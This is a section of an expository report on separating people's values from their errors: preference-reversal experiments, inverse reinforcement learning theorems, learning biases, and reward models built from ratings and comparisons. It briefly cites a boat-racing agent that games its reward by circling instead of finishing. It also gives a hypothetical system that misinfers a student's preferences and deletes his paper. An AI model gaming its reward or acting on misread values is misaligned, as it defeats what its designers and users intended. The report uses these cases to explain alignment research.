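The fact that some of Lichtenstein's respondents stood by their choices doesn't show that they had meant them, because people also stand by choices that are hard to defend. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, the last of the six rules says to take a bet if, for any given amount, it is at least as likely as the other bet to pay more than that amount. This was the most popular rule, accepted by 90% of participants, and it is hard to think of a reason for breaking it. Yet participants left almost half of the conflicts between this rule and their choices unresolved, even with an explanation on the screen. Nielsen and Rehbeck can't tell whether these people disagreed with the rule or didn't see how it applied, but confusion and fatigue are much more plausible explanations than a considered preference for worse bets. In a version of the experiment where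 keeping a choice for oneself cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

A changed choice can be equally hard to interpret. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only the rule about mixing in a third bet and the opposite rule. When people's bets conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the bets to fit it 31% of the time, whichever of the two rules it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to inattention, and people who did worse on the comprehension questions were more likely to accept the opposite rule. Even so, some participants seem to have been willing to follow any rule they had agreed to.

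The more reflective participants did not favour the rule either. Those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their bets about twice as often as they dropped the rule (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores changed their bets about as often as they dropped the rule (27% against 30%). If careful thought led people to accept this rule, we would expect the opposite pattern. The result is a correlation, though, and the high scorers may have felt freer to admit that they had changed their minds about the rule.

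Ruth's planner also faces the difficulty that most of these rules don't determine which choice to change. The participant who wavered between the $10 and $6 bets could satisfy the rule by taking either bet both times. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't analyse whether revisions made people more or less cautious, because they had selected the bets to produce as many violations as possible. Their experiment shows that many people regard an inconsistency as a mistake, but not whether they agree on which choice was the mistake.

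### Reconsidering retirement investments

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball's experiment gives more information about what people settled on. They asked 596 Cornell University students to choose between imaginary investments that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. The students saw the same investments in seven formats. One showed two chance events in sequence, each with 50% odds, and another showed only the final outcomes and their overall chances. In the first of these two formats, 25% of students chose a particular investment, compared with 43% in the second.

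A computer then showed each student pairs of conflicting choices and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students could change either choice, change both or keep both. The computer also showed them about as many matching pairs, so that being asked to reconsider didn't always mean something was wrong. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46% of the conflicting pairs and only 1.9% of the matching ones. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, conflicts fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%. Circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

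One kind of conflict didn't become less common. Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had already turned down a safe one, in 13.9% of possible cases at the beginning and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that this might reflect a real preference, since giving up a sure thing could change what counts as a loss. But the theory they tested predicts that people will take more risk after turning down the safe investment, whereas about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. If the students had reasons for choosing differently, they didn't all have the same one.

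People become more consistent when they can revise their choices, even if no one mentions a rule or points out a conflict. In a study by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, described by Benjamin and colleagues, participants made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them. On an index where 1 means that a person's choices fit expected utility theory perfectly, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761. This closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect fit, though participants could revise only some of their choices.

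### What a revision could mean

Someone who revises a choice may have discovered what she preferred all along. She may instead have had no preference until she saw the two choices side by side, and formed one then. Or she may have revised her choice because she guessed that the experimenters wanted her to be consistent.

The matching pairs in the Cornell experiment were meant partly to test whether students revised their answers to please the experimenters. They show that students didn't change their answers just because they were asked to reconsider. But the screen for a conflicting pair also told students that they had chosen different options in the two questions, which many people would take as a hint that they had made a mistake. The screen for a matching pair contained no such hint, so the difference between 46% and 1.9% can't show how much the hint mattered. When asked why they had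 revised, only about 1% of students said they were choosing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Benjamin and colleagues sensibly put little weight on this, because people may not notice such a motive or may not want to admit it.

The students' other explanations are evidence about whether they had discovered a preference or formed one. Of those explaining a revision, 45.7% said they had made a mistake when they first chose. Another 38.4% chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues interpret both answers as support for the rule, and think the second group had come to understand their preferences better. Taken literally, though, the second answer means that the experiment changed what these students wanted. Students who kept conflicting choices most often said that the two situations were different enough to justify choosing differently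 (56.8%), while 24.9% said that some of the options were equally good. For students who were indifferent, neither choice was a mistake, and a planner could give them either option.

### Starting people from opposite frames

A better test would start people from opposite frames and see whether they reach the same choice without prompting and keep to it later. Suppose 200 people consider a pair of bets like Ruth's. Half begin by picking one bet and half by pricing both. At first, 70% of the pickers and 30% of the pricers favour the P-bet. Everyone then does the other task, with a calculator and plenty of time to change any answer, but nobody mentions consistency.

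If about 60% of each group end up favouring the P-bet in both tasks, the task they started with no longer affects the result. If the figure is 70% for people who picked first and 30% for people who priced first, each person may be consistent, but they have probably adjusted their second answer to fit their first. They would then have formed the preference on the spot, and a planner would have no reason to trust it over the one they would have formed by starting with the other task. If most people remain inconsistent until someone points it out, prompting must explain much of the revision in the other experiments.

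The follow-up matters because equal percentages could hide many individuals changing their answers. It should use new bets of the same kind and start each person on the other task, since people might otherwise repeat an arbitrary answer they remember. If the same individuals still favoured the P-bet, the planner would have good evidence of a settled preference. Passing the test would show that their answers depended on something about them rather than on which question came first. It wouldn't prove that they had weighed risk well, because a bias that affects both tasks could also produce agreement.

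Benjamin and colleagues describe earlier experiments that covered part of this test. Paolo Crosetto and Alexia Gaudeul let people keep changing their choice for 20 seconds. At first, adding an option that was clearly worse than one of the others made people more likely to choose the better of those two. By the end, this effect had disappeared, so people made similar choices whether or not they saw the extra option, even though nobody had pointed out an inconsistency. But the experiment lasted only 20 seconds, so it doesn't show whether they would choose the same way a month later.

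Other experimenters used the choice between health programmes described in terms of lives saved or lives lost, and asked some people to write down their reasons before choosing. In Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley's experiment, this eliminated the difference in choices between the two wordings. In three experiments by Winston Sieck and Frank Yates, which also included a choice between gambles, it reduced the effect of the presentation but didn't eliminate it. Each person saw only one version, so they couldn't have been trying to reconcile two answers. But writing down reasons can make people worse at some tasks, particularly those that depend on feelings, so choices that become consistent this way don't necessarily reflect people's preferences more accurately.

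The Cornell experiment comes closest to testing whether people keep to their revised choices. If students were uncovering stable preferences, their revised choices should agree across the two sessions more than their original ones. Agreement was only slightly higher, at 72.2% for the revised choices and 68.1% for the original ones. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session and might reasonably have chosen differently. Among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%. Choosing at random between two options would produce 50% agreement.

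By the end of the second session, students' choices in different formats matched in more than 90% of the cases where the rules required it. Their choices had become much more consistent within a session than between sessions. This suggests that some of the revision made their answers consistent that day without bringing them closer to a lasting preference. Some students may also have been nearly indifferent, and so could change their minds between sessions without losing much. Because the computer pointed out the conflicts in both sessions, the experiment can't show how consistent the students would have become unprompted.

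Ruth's planner can't test both starting tasks on the same two bets, because Ruth can only do one task first. But the planner could use twenty similar pairs of bets, have her start by picking for ten of them and by pricing for the other ten, and then let her revise all her answers in her own time. If she ended up favouring the P-bet about equally often in both sets, and did so again a month later with the starting tasks swapped, the planner could reasonably disregard her $5 price. If her final answers depended on which task came first, asking her to reconsider would only let the planner choose the result by choosing the starting task.

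## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Ruth's planner can watch her, question her and let her revise her answers, but may still not know which response to trust. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they build systems that infer what people value from what they do. They have shown that an observer who knew what Ruth would do in every possible situation still couldn't work out her values without assuming something about how she makes mistakes.

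### Working backwards from behaviour to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer has to supply a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action, and a carelessly chosen function can produce odd behaviour. One system that played a boat-racing game never finished the course, because it could earn a high score by going round in circles and crashing. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function behind it.

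A system that only copies people can't do better than they do, and it may fail in situations that nobody has demonstrated. Inferring what people were trying to achieve would help with both problems. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of this approach. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

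To get from actions to rewards, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people turn one into the other. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always. If v(a) is the value of option a, the chance of choosing it is:

Pr(a) = exp(βv(a)) / Σ exp(βv(b))

The sum covers all the options. A person with a very high β nearly always takes the best option, and a person with a β of 0 chooses at random. With two options, the difference in value is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, divided by β. If Ruth picks the P-bet on 60 of 100 occasions and β is 1, the P-bet is better for her by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 units.

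This model, called Boltzmann rationality, allows for random slips, but it would count a constant fear of losing as one of Ruth's preferences.

### Four explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how people err. They describe a person by a reward function R and a decision procedure p, which turns R into behaviour. (They call p the "planner", but this report uses that word only for the outside party who wants to help.) The behaviour π lists what the person does in every possible situation, and R and p explain it if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows all of π, so the difficulty can't come from a shortage of data.

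Their theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, there is a decision procedure p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the procedure that produces π whatever the rewards are. If Ruth would pick the P-bet and price the $-bet at $5 no matter what she valued, her choices would be consistent with any values.

Nobody believes that Ruth is like that, but more plausible procedures create the same problem. Each explanation in the table predicts that she will pick the P-bet, then price it at $3.70 and the $-bet at $5.

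| Explanation | P-bet's value to her | $-bet's value to her | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| She misprices | $3.70 | $3.60 | Picks correctly, but adds $1.40 to the $-bet when pricing |
| She mischooses | $3.70 | $5.00 | Prices correctly, but takes $1.40 off the $-bet when picking |
| Her values depend on the task | $3.70 | $3.60 when picking, $5.00 when pricing | Never errs |
| Her values and procedure are both reversed | −$3.70 | −$3.60 | Reverses the sign of every value, then acts as if mispricing |

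A planner will give her the P-bet if the planner believes her pricing is mistaken, or the $-bet if the planner believes her choice is mistaken. If her values depend on the task, the planner should give her whichever bet she favours in the task at hand. If she always acts against her values, she dislikes both bets and money in general, and the planner would help her most by taking her money away.

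More observations can refute a particular version of one of these explanations, but not the values it attributes to Ruth. In an earlier example, she took the $-bet over $4.50 in cash. She wouldn't do that if the bet were worth $3.60 to her and she erred only when naming a price. But someone who thinks she misprices can reply that she overvalues the $-bet by $1.40 whenever she compares it with a sum of money. This revised explanation fits her pick, her prices and her choice of the bet over the cash, and under it the P-bet is still the better one for her.

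### What a wrong guess could cost

Suppose a system has to act for Ruth using some plan m. Let V_R(m) be the total reward she can expect from that plan if her reward function is R. As before, the plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best plan:

Regret(m, R) = max V_R(m′) − V_R(m), taking the maximum over all plans m′

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. The theorem implies that for every plan there is some reward function under which the plan's regret is at least half the largest regret that any plan could have under any reward function.

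To see why, let R be the reward function with the largest gap G between its best and worst plans. Under −R, the best and worst plans swap places. If m falls short of the best plan by r under R, it beats the worst plan by G − r, which is its regret under −R. The two regrets add up to G, so at least one is G/2 or more.

Suppose each bet could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Ruth. A system that always gives her the P-bet could leave her 2 units worse off than if she had the better bet, because the P-bet might be worth −1 and the $-bet 1. A system that chooses by tossing a coin would leave her at most 1 unit worse off on average, and no system can guarantee a smaller average loss.

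This is a worst case, and most worst cases in this calculation are far-fetched, such as one in which Ruth hates money. The bound shows that behaviour can't rule out even these far-fetched cases, so something other than behaviour has to. It doesn't predict that a system which learns from behaviour will do badly.

### Why the simplest explanation may be absurd

Scientists often have more explanations than their data can separate, and they usually prefer the simplest. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a straight line, but scientists would normally draw the line. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the same preference could make it possible to infer values from behaviour. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

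Any explanation of Ruth's behaviour has to contain enough information to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations come very close to this minimum:

- She values nothing, and behaves as she does regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
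- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A programmer who had a program for Ruth's behaviour could write any of these by adding a few lines. A realistic explanation seems to need much more, because it has to state how far each response departs from her values. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An explanation has to specify how large this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

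Simplicity doesn't distinguish a realistic explanation from its reverse either, because negating both the values and the procedure leaves the behaviour unchanged and hardly lengthens the program.

Changing the measure of complexity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar problems arise if the measure also counts the program's running time. Requiring the values and the procedure to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to still allow others that use one absurd explanation in some situations and another elsewhere.

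### Where the argument is informal

The theorem that any values fit any behaviour is fully proved, but the argument about simplicity is less rigorous. The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the character 0 stands for the realistic explanation of Ruth and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, take little code. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition, and they describe their two main results about simplicity as semi-formal.

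They also only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than absurd ones. They support this by pointing out that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, that changing the order of questions can change how people judge their own values, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating values from errors. This is decent evidence that separating the two takes judgement, but it doesn't measure the length of any program.

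The conjecture could fail if the shortest way to generate Ruth's behaviour is to describe her real values and biases and work out what they lead to. An absurd explanation would then have to include that description plus a few extra lines, so the realistic one would be slightly shorter. Even a slight difference can matter, because the usual way of turning lengths into probabilities halves the probability for each extra bit. A 20-bit advantage would favour the realistic explanation by about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't exclude this, since it treats explanations as equally simple when their lengths differ by less than a chosen constant. But a different programming language could easily shift the difference by more than 20 bits, so such odds might depend more on the choice of language than on Ruth.

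### Ambiguity that more observation can remove

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous even when people make no mistakes. Choices can't reveal whether every reward has been doubled or had 10 added to it, but this is harmless because the ranking of options stays the same. A single choice also doesn't show how much better the chosen option is, but if Ruth never erred, an observer could find out by offering her each bet against various sums of cash. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe is worse because it affects the ranking and can remain after the observer has seen every possible choice.

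Their result also differs from Oliver's claim that a third party can't tell which of two inconsistent responses is accurate, because the theorem applies equally to people who are always consistent. If Ruth favoured the P-bet in every task, an observer could still suppose that she really preferred the $-bet and made the same mistake each time. The theorem does not support Oliver's view that neither response need be a mistake. Ruth's actual choices fit that explanation, but they fit the other three explanations equally well.

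Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. Both arguments identify a missing premise, but what Ruth prefers may be a fact about her, and evidence other than behaviour might reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong hand at poker and calls a confident bet from her opponent, Bob. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could read the code and see which calculation it performed.

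The programmer would still need to know that a variable named "probability of winning" actually represented that probability. A neuroscientist looking inside Ruth's brain would have the same problem on a much larger scale. Bernheim doubts, for a similar reason, that brain scans could settle whether someone is too impatient.

People judge one another's preferences and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. Goldin and Reck relied on one when they assumed that workers who choose the same way under both defaults prefer what they choose. The theorem shows that inferring preferences from behaviour requires such assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

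Some machine-learning researchers hope that a system could learn these assumptions from people. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that systems can learn users' intentions accurately enough, partly because most people can learn the intentions of others. They compare this to learning to tell cats from dogs, which a system does from pictures that people have labelled. If people labelled some of Ruth's responses as mistakes, a system could probably learn to predict the labels, but the labellers would have supplied the normative assumption.

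### A complete record of what someone would do

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised the problem in a 2015 essay, before Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including being asked a question, and using these to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, and argued that it was still far from solved.

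Christiano's main point is that making a model's predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve it, doesn't separate a person's values from their errors. A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to copy that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the system has to know which parts of the behaviour to discard. He writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He also doubts that describing how people depart from rationality would be any easier than describing their behaviour in full.

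Christiano thinks the problem is manageable in narrow domains, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. An engineer who infers a driver's goals from a trip across town can assume that the driver wants to arrive and that small swerves are noise, and probably nobody will object. He thinks the approach probably won't work for designing a city or running a company, where experts disagree about what counts as a mistake.

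### Building known biases into the model

One reply is to model the biases that psychologists have found and infer values and biases together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that multiplies the value of anything d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience.

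In one of their examples, a woman called Alice walks towards a vegetarian cafe, passes close to a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to an identical shop nearer to where she began. Hyperbolic discounting can explain her route. Suppose the cafe is worth 100 to her, the doughnut shop is worth 60, and k is 1:

| Where Alice is | Doughnut shop | Cafe | She heads for |
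|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps from the shop, 6 from the cafe | 60 / 5 = 12 | 100 / 7 = 14.3 | the cafe |
| 1 step from the shop, 3 from the cafe | 60 / 2 = 30 | 100 / 4 = 25 | the doughnut shop |

Evans and colleagues consider many combinations of values, beliefs and discount rates, and give more weight to those that make the observed route likely. In one test, the person chose the doughnut shop two times out of three, but the method gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. Using a version without hyperbolic discounting, they inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated her visit to the cafe as noise.

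The figure of 0.59 is only slightly better than a coin toss, and it depends on how likely Evans and colleagues thought random noise was before they saw any choices. It also depends on their decision to define preferring the cafe as giving it the higher value before discounting. This is the same long-run criterion that favoured the judgement Martin made a month ahead. Other explanations of Martin's impatience would also explain Alice's route.

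To support their approach, the researchers asked 120 people to rate explanations of routes like Alice's. People who had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. This is good evidence that ordinary observers share the researchers' normative assumption, at least for choices about doughnuts. That agreement is useful to a designer who wants a system to judge people as most others would, but it doesn't establish that Alice herself would call her visit a mistake.

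Knowing someone's bias can even help an observer infer what they value. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole, with a larger reward in one direction than in the other. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the move. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But an observer who didn't know she was an optimist could misread that move.

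### Learning the biases from data

Psychologists don't know every bias, and assuming the wrong one can lead to strange conclusions about what a person values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and ends up working through the night and missing the deadline. He underestimated the work, but a system that could explain his behaviour only by impatience might conclude that he enjoys writing at night, and delete the paper so that he could enjoy writing it again.

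Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn the decision procedure from behaviour. They knew about the theorem, so they added assumptions. In both methods, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. In one, they also assumed they knew the person's rewards in some tasks, so the network could learn the biases from those tasks. In the other, they also assumed the person was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal person and then let it adjust to the real behaviour.

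They tested the methods on simulated people so that they could set the true rewards and check the inferred rewards against them. Each simulated person moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some were impatient, shortsighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half also chose noisily. Each method's score is the share of the possible reward that a system would collect by acting on the inferred rewards. Averaged over 12 kinds of people, a network that treated everyone as optimal scored 67%, and one that treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational scored 80%. The method with known rewards scored 90%, and the method that started from an optimal person scored 86%.

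They also ran a version that learned rewards and procedure together without first assuming how rational people are. The results for optimal people illustrate Christiano's point about accuracy. The middle column shows how often each method predicted a person's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Possible reward collected |
|---|---|---|
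| Learn both, with no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal person | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn the procedure from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Assume an optimal person and calculate exactly | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted behaviour best inferred almost nothing about what the simulated people wanted, while the worst predictor inferred the most. Several moves were often equally good, so a method could predict the wrong move and still be right about what the person wanted. The exact method did well because its assumption was true, and its score fell to 8.7% when the simulated people chose noisily but had no systematic bias.

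Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but that the inaccuracy of their neural network outweighed the benefit of the added flexibility. Better networks might reduce that loss in accuracy, but the method would still need the starting assumption that the researchers had to supply.

Ruth's planner would be using a similar method if they used the errors she made with riskless copies of her bets to correct her prices. Like Shah and colleagues, the planner would have to assume that she errs in the same way in both tasks.

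### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

No model of human error will ever be exactly right, so it matters how much a small inaccuracy in the model can distort the values inferred with it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate model of behaviour leads to mostly accurate inferred rewards. If it does, researchers can expect better answers as they gradually improve their models. If a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the rewards, the problem may be insurmountable in practice.

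Suppose a woman is just willing to give up 100 units of enjoyment today for a pleasure in retirement, 40 years away. If she discounts the future by 2% a year, that pleasure will be worth 100 × 1.02⁴⁰, or about 221 units, when it comes. If she discounts by 5%, it will be worth about 704. An observer who misjudges her discount rate by three percentage points could therefore misjudge how much she will enjoy that pleasure by a factor of about three.

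An observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that this kind of error can be catastrophic. For example, an observer who mistakenly thinks there was another apple in the kitchen will conclude that Erna, the dinner guest, doesn't like apples.

Skalse and Abate work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the most common models before those models lead to faulty conclusions about rewards. Their analysis helps a designer who has already decided how values relate to behaviour and wants to know how precise a model must be. But no one can measure a departure from the true relationship without first saying what that relationship is. If two designers disagree about whether Ruth makes her mistake when pricing or when choosing, each can use the analysis to find fault with the other's model.

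The danger also depends on what the inferred reward function is used for. Skalse and Abate point out that a system which only imitates people can use a reward function that doesn't match their real intentions, as long as it helps the system imitate them. If the system is meant to give people what they want, the reward function has to match those intentions.

### Holding preferences fixed while the context changes

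Recent work on robots handles context by building a stable preference into the model. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a kitchen robot whose owner doesn't mind it passing over the stove when it's cold, but wants the robot to keep its distance when the stove is hot. A method that treats each situation as a new task would have to learn two reward functions. *Context Matters* instead assumes that the owner cares equally about safety in both situations, and that heat changes how much the distance matters for safety.

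The reward function has two layers. For each feature, such as distance from the stove, the robot learns an adjusted score between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation. When the stove is off, every distance gets the same score. The robot then learns how the owner weighs the adjusted scores against one another. To learn the adjustments, the robot shows the owner two situations and asks in which one, if either, it respects a particular feature better. In simulations, the method reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with about a tenth as many questions about overall preferences. Twelve people also used it successfully to teach a robot their own preferences.

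The designers assume that context changes how much a feature matters but not the underlying preference, and the owner fills in the details by answering questions. This is clearly sensible for a stove, because heat makes closeness dangerous. Ruth's case has a similar structure but lacks that justification. Naming a price probably makes the $16 prize more prominent to her, but it doesn't change the prize or her chance of winning it. If a designer let the model adjust the prize's importance to the task, both her pick and her prices would fit one stable preference, and neither would count as a mistake. Without that adjustment, at least one response would have to be an error. The model can represent a change in what deserves attention without showing whether that change is a reason or a distraction.

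### Inferring values from someone who is still learning

Most methods assume that a person's decision procedure stays the same while the algorithm observes their choices. Someone who has just joined a film service may not yet know which films she likes, so her early choices are partly experiments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person when it sees her choices but not how much she enjoys the films.

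They first assume only that her average regret shrinks towards zero. For example, if her total regret after T choices is at most √T, the average is at most 0.1 per choice after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by guessing that her most recent choice is her favourite. Over T choices, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than hers if the best and worst options differ in value by at most 1.

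But the observer can't learn how she values anything else. Suppose she watches a thriller every time. She may love thrillers and dislike all other films, or she may like every kind equally. Her regret is zero in both cases, so no method can distinguish them. The difference matters if the service has no thrillers to offer.

The observer can learn more by assuming that her choices gradually approach the Boltzmann pattern. If she eventually chooses thrillers 70% of the time and comedies 20%, and β is 1, her reward for thrillers is higher than her reward for comedies by ln(70/20), or about 1.25 units. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, averaging her choices over time gives increasingly accurate estimates of her full reward function. The estimates depend on her occasional choices of other films, even though those choices look like mistakes.

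In both versions, the researchers assume that she gets better at serving her values, so her later choices deserve more trust than her earlier ones. This assumption is reasonable for someone exploring films, but less so for someone acquiring a habit she will regret, because her behaviour settles down in much the same way. The same difficulty arose with the bidders in repeated auctions, who may have been copying the market price. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, and leave more realistic learners for later work.

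### The same formula in economics

Economists have long used dynamic discrete choice models to estimate preferences from sequences of choices. Rawat and Rust compare these models with inverse reinforcement learning and find that the two often use the same formula for the probability of each choice, and that researchers in both fields assume people are rational. Economists have also used dynamic discrete choice models to evaluate policies. One study of the Danish car market found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would make most citizens better off.

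The two fields explain the formula differently. In the economists' models, people always choose the option that is best for them at that moment, and their choices look random only because the observer doesn't know everything they know about their situation. In some inverse reinforcement learning models, the formula follows from assuming that people like varying their choices for its own sake, which Rawat and Rust find hard to justify in economic terms. Other machine learning researchers treat the variation as error.

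These interpretations can lead to opposite advice. Suppose again that Ruth picks the P-bet on 60 of 100 occasions. With β equal to 1 and the average value of the $-bet set to 0, the P-bet has an average value of about 0.41. A planner could let her choose each time or always give her the P-bet:

| Why her choices vary | Value of choosing for herself | Value of always getting the P-bet |
|---|---|---|
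| She knows something the observer doesn't | ln(1.5 + 1) = 0.92 | 0.41 |
| She makes random mistakes | 0.6 × 0.41 = 0.24 | 0.41 |

If the economists are right about Ruth, she had a good reason each time she picked the $-bet, and a planner who took away that option would leave her about half a unit worse off per occasion. If her 40 picks of the $-bet were slips, removing it would leave her about 0.16 units better off. Both calculations use the same 100 choices and the same estimate of the difference between the bets. To decide which explanation is right, the planner would need other evidence, such as whether Ruth could say what had been different on the days when she picked the $-bet.

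## What ratings, comparisons and engagement tell an AI developer

Companies that build chatbots collect both kinds of response that conflicted in Ruth's case. They ask people to choose between two answers, as Ruth chose between two bets, or to score each answer by itself, as she priced each bet. Social media companies rely more on engagement, meaning what people click on and how long they stay. A developer who wants to give users what they prefer has to decide, like the planner, what each kind of evidence shows about those preferences.

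### How a model learns from comparisons

Developers usually train a chatbot on human judgements in three steps. First, hired annotators compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get high scores. The reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen, so the developer does not have to pay people to judge every answer.

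Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that an annotator chooses A is:

Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β set to 1, so the difference between the scores is again the logarithm of the odds. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance.

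During training, each human choice produces a penalty equal to −ln of the probability the model gave that choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chooses A and 1.31 when the annotator chooses B. Training changes the scores to minimise the total penalty. When annotators have given ratings instead, the developer can train the model to predict the ratings. In both cases the model learns one number for each answer and treats whatever that number can't explain as noise.

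### Ratings against comparisons

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons of the same answers agree. Annotators rated answers from a small language model on a scale from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators compared the answers in pairs and could call them equal. Two ratings imply a comparison, since an answer rated 5 should beat one rated 4. The table shows how often each combination of implied and direct comparison occurred in 500 pairs.

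| | Compared as equal | First answer chosen | Second answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. Only 14.2% of all pairs were strict reversals like Ruth's, in which one answer got the higher rating and the other won the comparison. In 45.0%, one method produced a tie and the other did not. The paper's introduction gives the disagreement rate for people as 58%, but its tables show that this figure is for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an AI model that did the same tasks.

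Many of those ties may not involve any conflict. In 27.5% of pairs, the ratings were equal but the comparison had a winner, which can easily happen on a coarse scale when two answers both deserve a 6 and one is slightly better. The coarse scale doesn't explain the 17.5% of pairs in which the ratings differed but the comparison was a tie.

People also disagree with one another when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called the answers equal, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring ratings against comparisons in the same way gives 63.1% (40.6 + 45.0 / 2). So changing the method produced about as much disagreement as changing the person.

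People often answer differently even when they repeat the same task. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers, they favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% if they had first called that answer much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. Much of the conflict between ratings and comparisons may therefore be ordinary inconsistency. An experimenter could test this by having the same people do each task twice and checking whether their answers differ more between tasks than within them.

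The annotators' explanations don't show a clear pattern either. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one, while those who rated it marked it down for being dense. The paper's summary describes the opposite tendency, in which dense answers get higher ratings and accurate ones win comparisons. Lichtenstein and Slovic had much better evidence about bets, because they predicted the direction of the reversals in advance.

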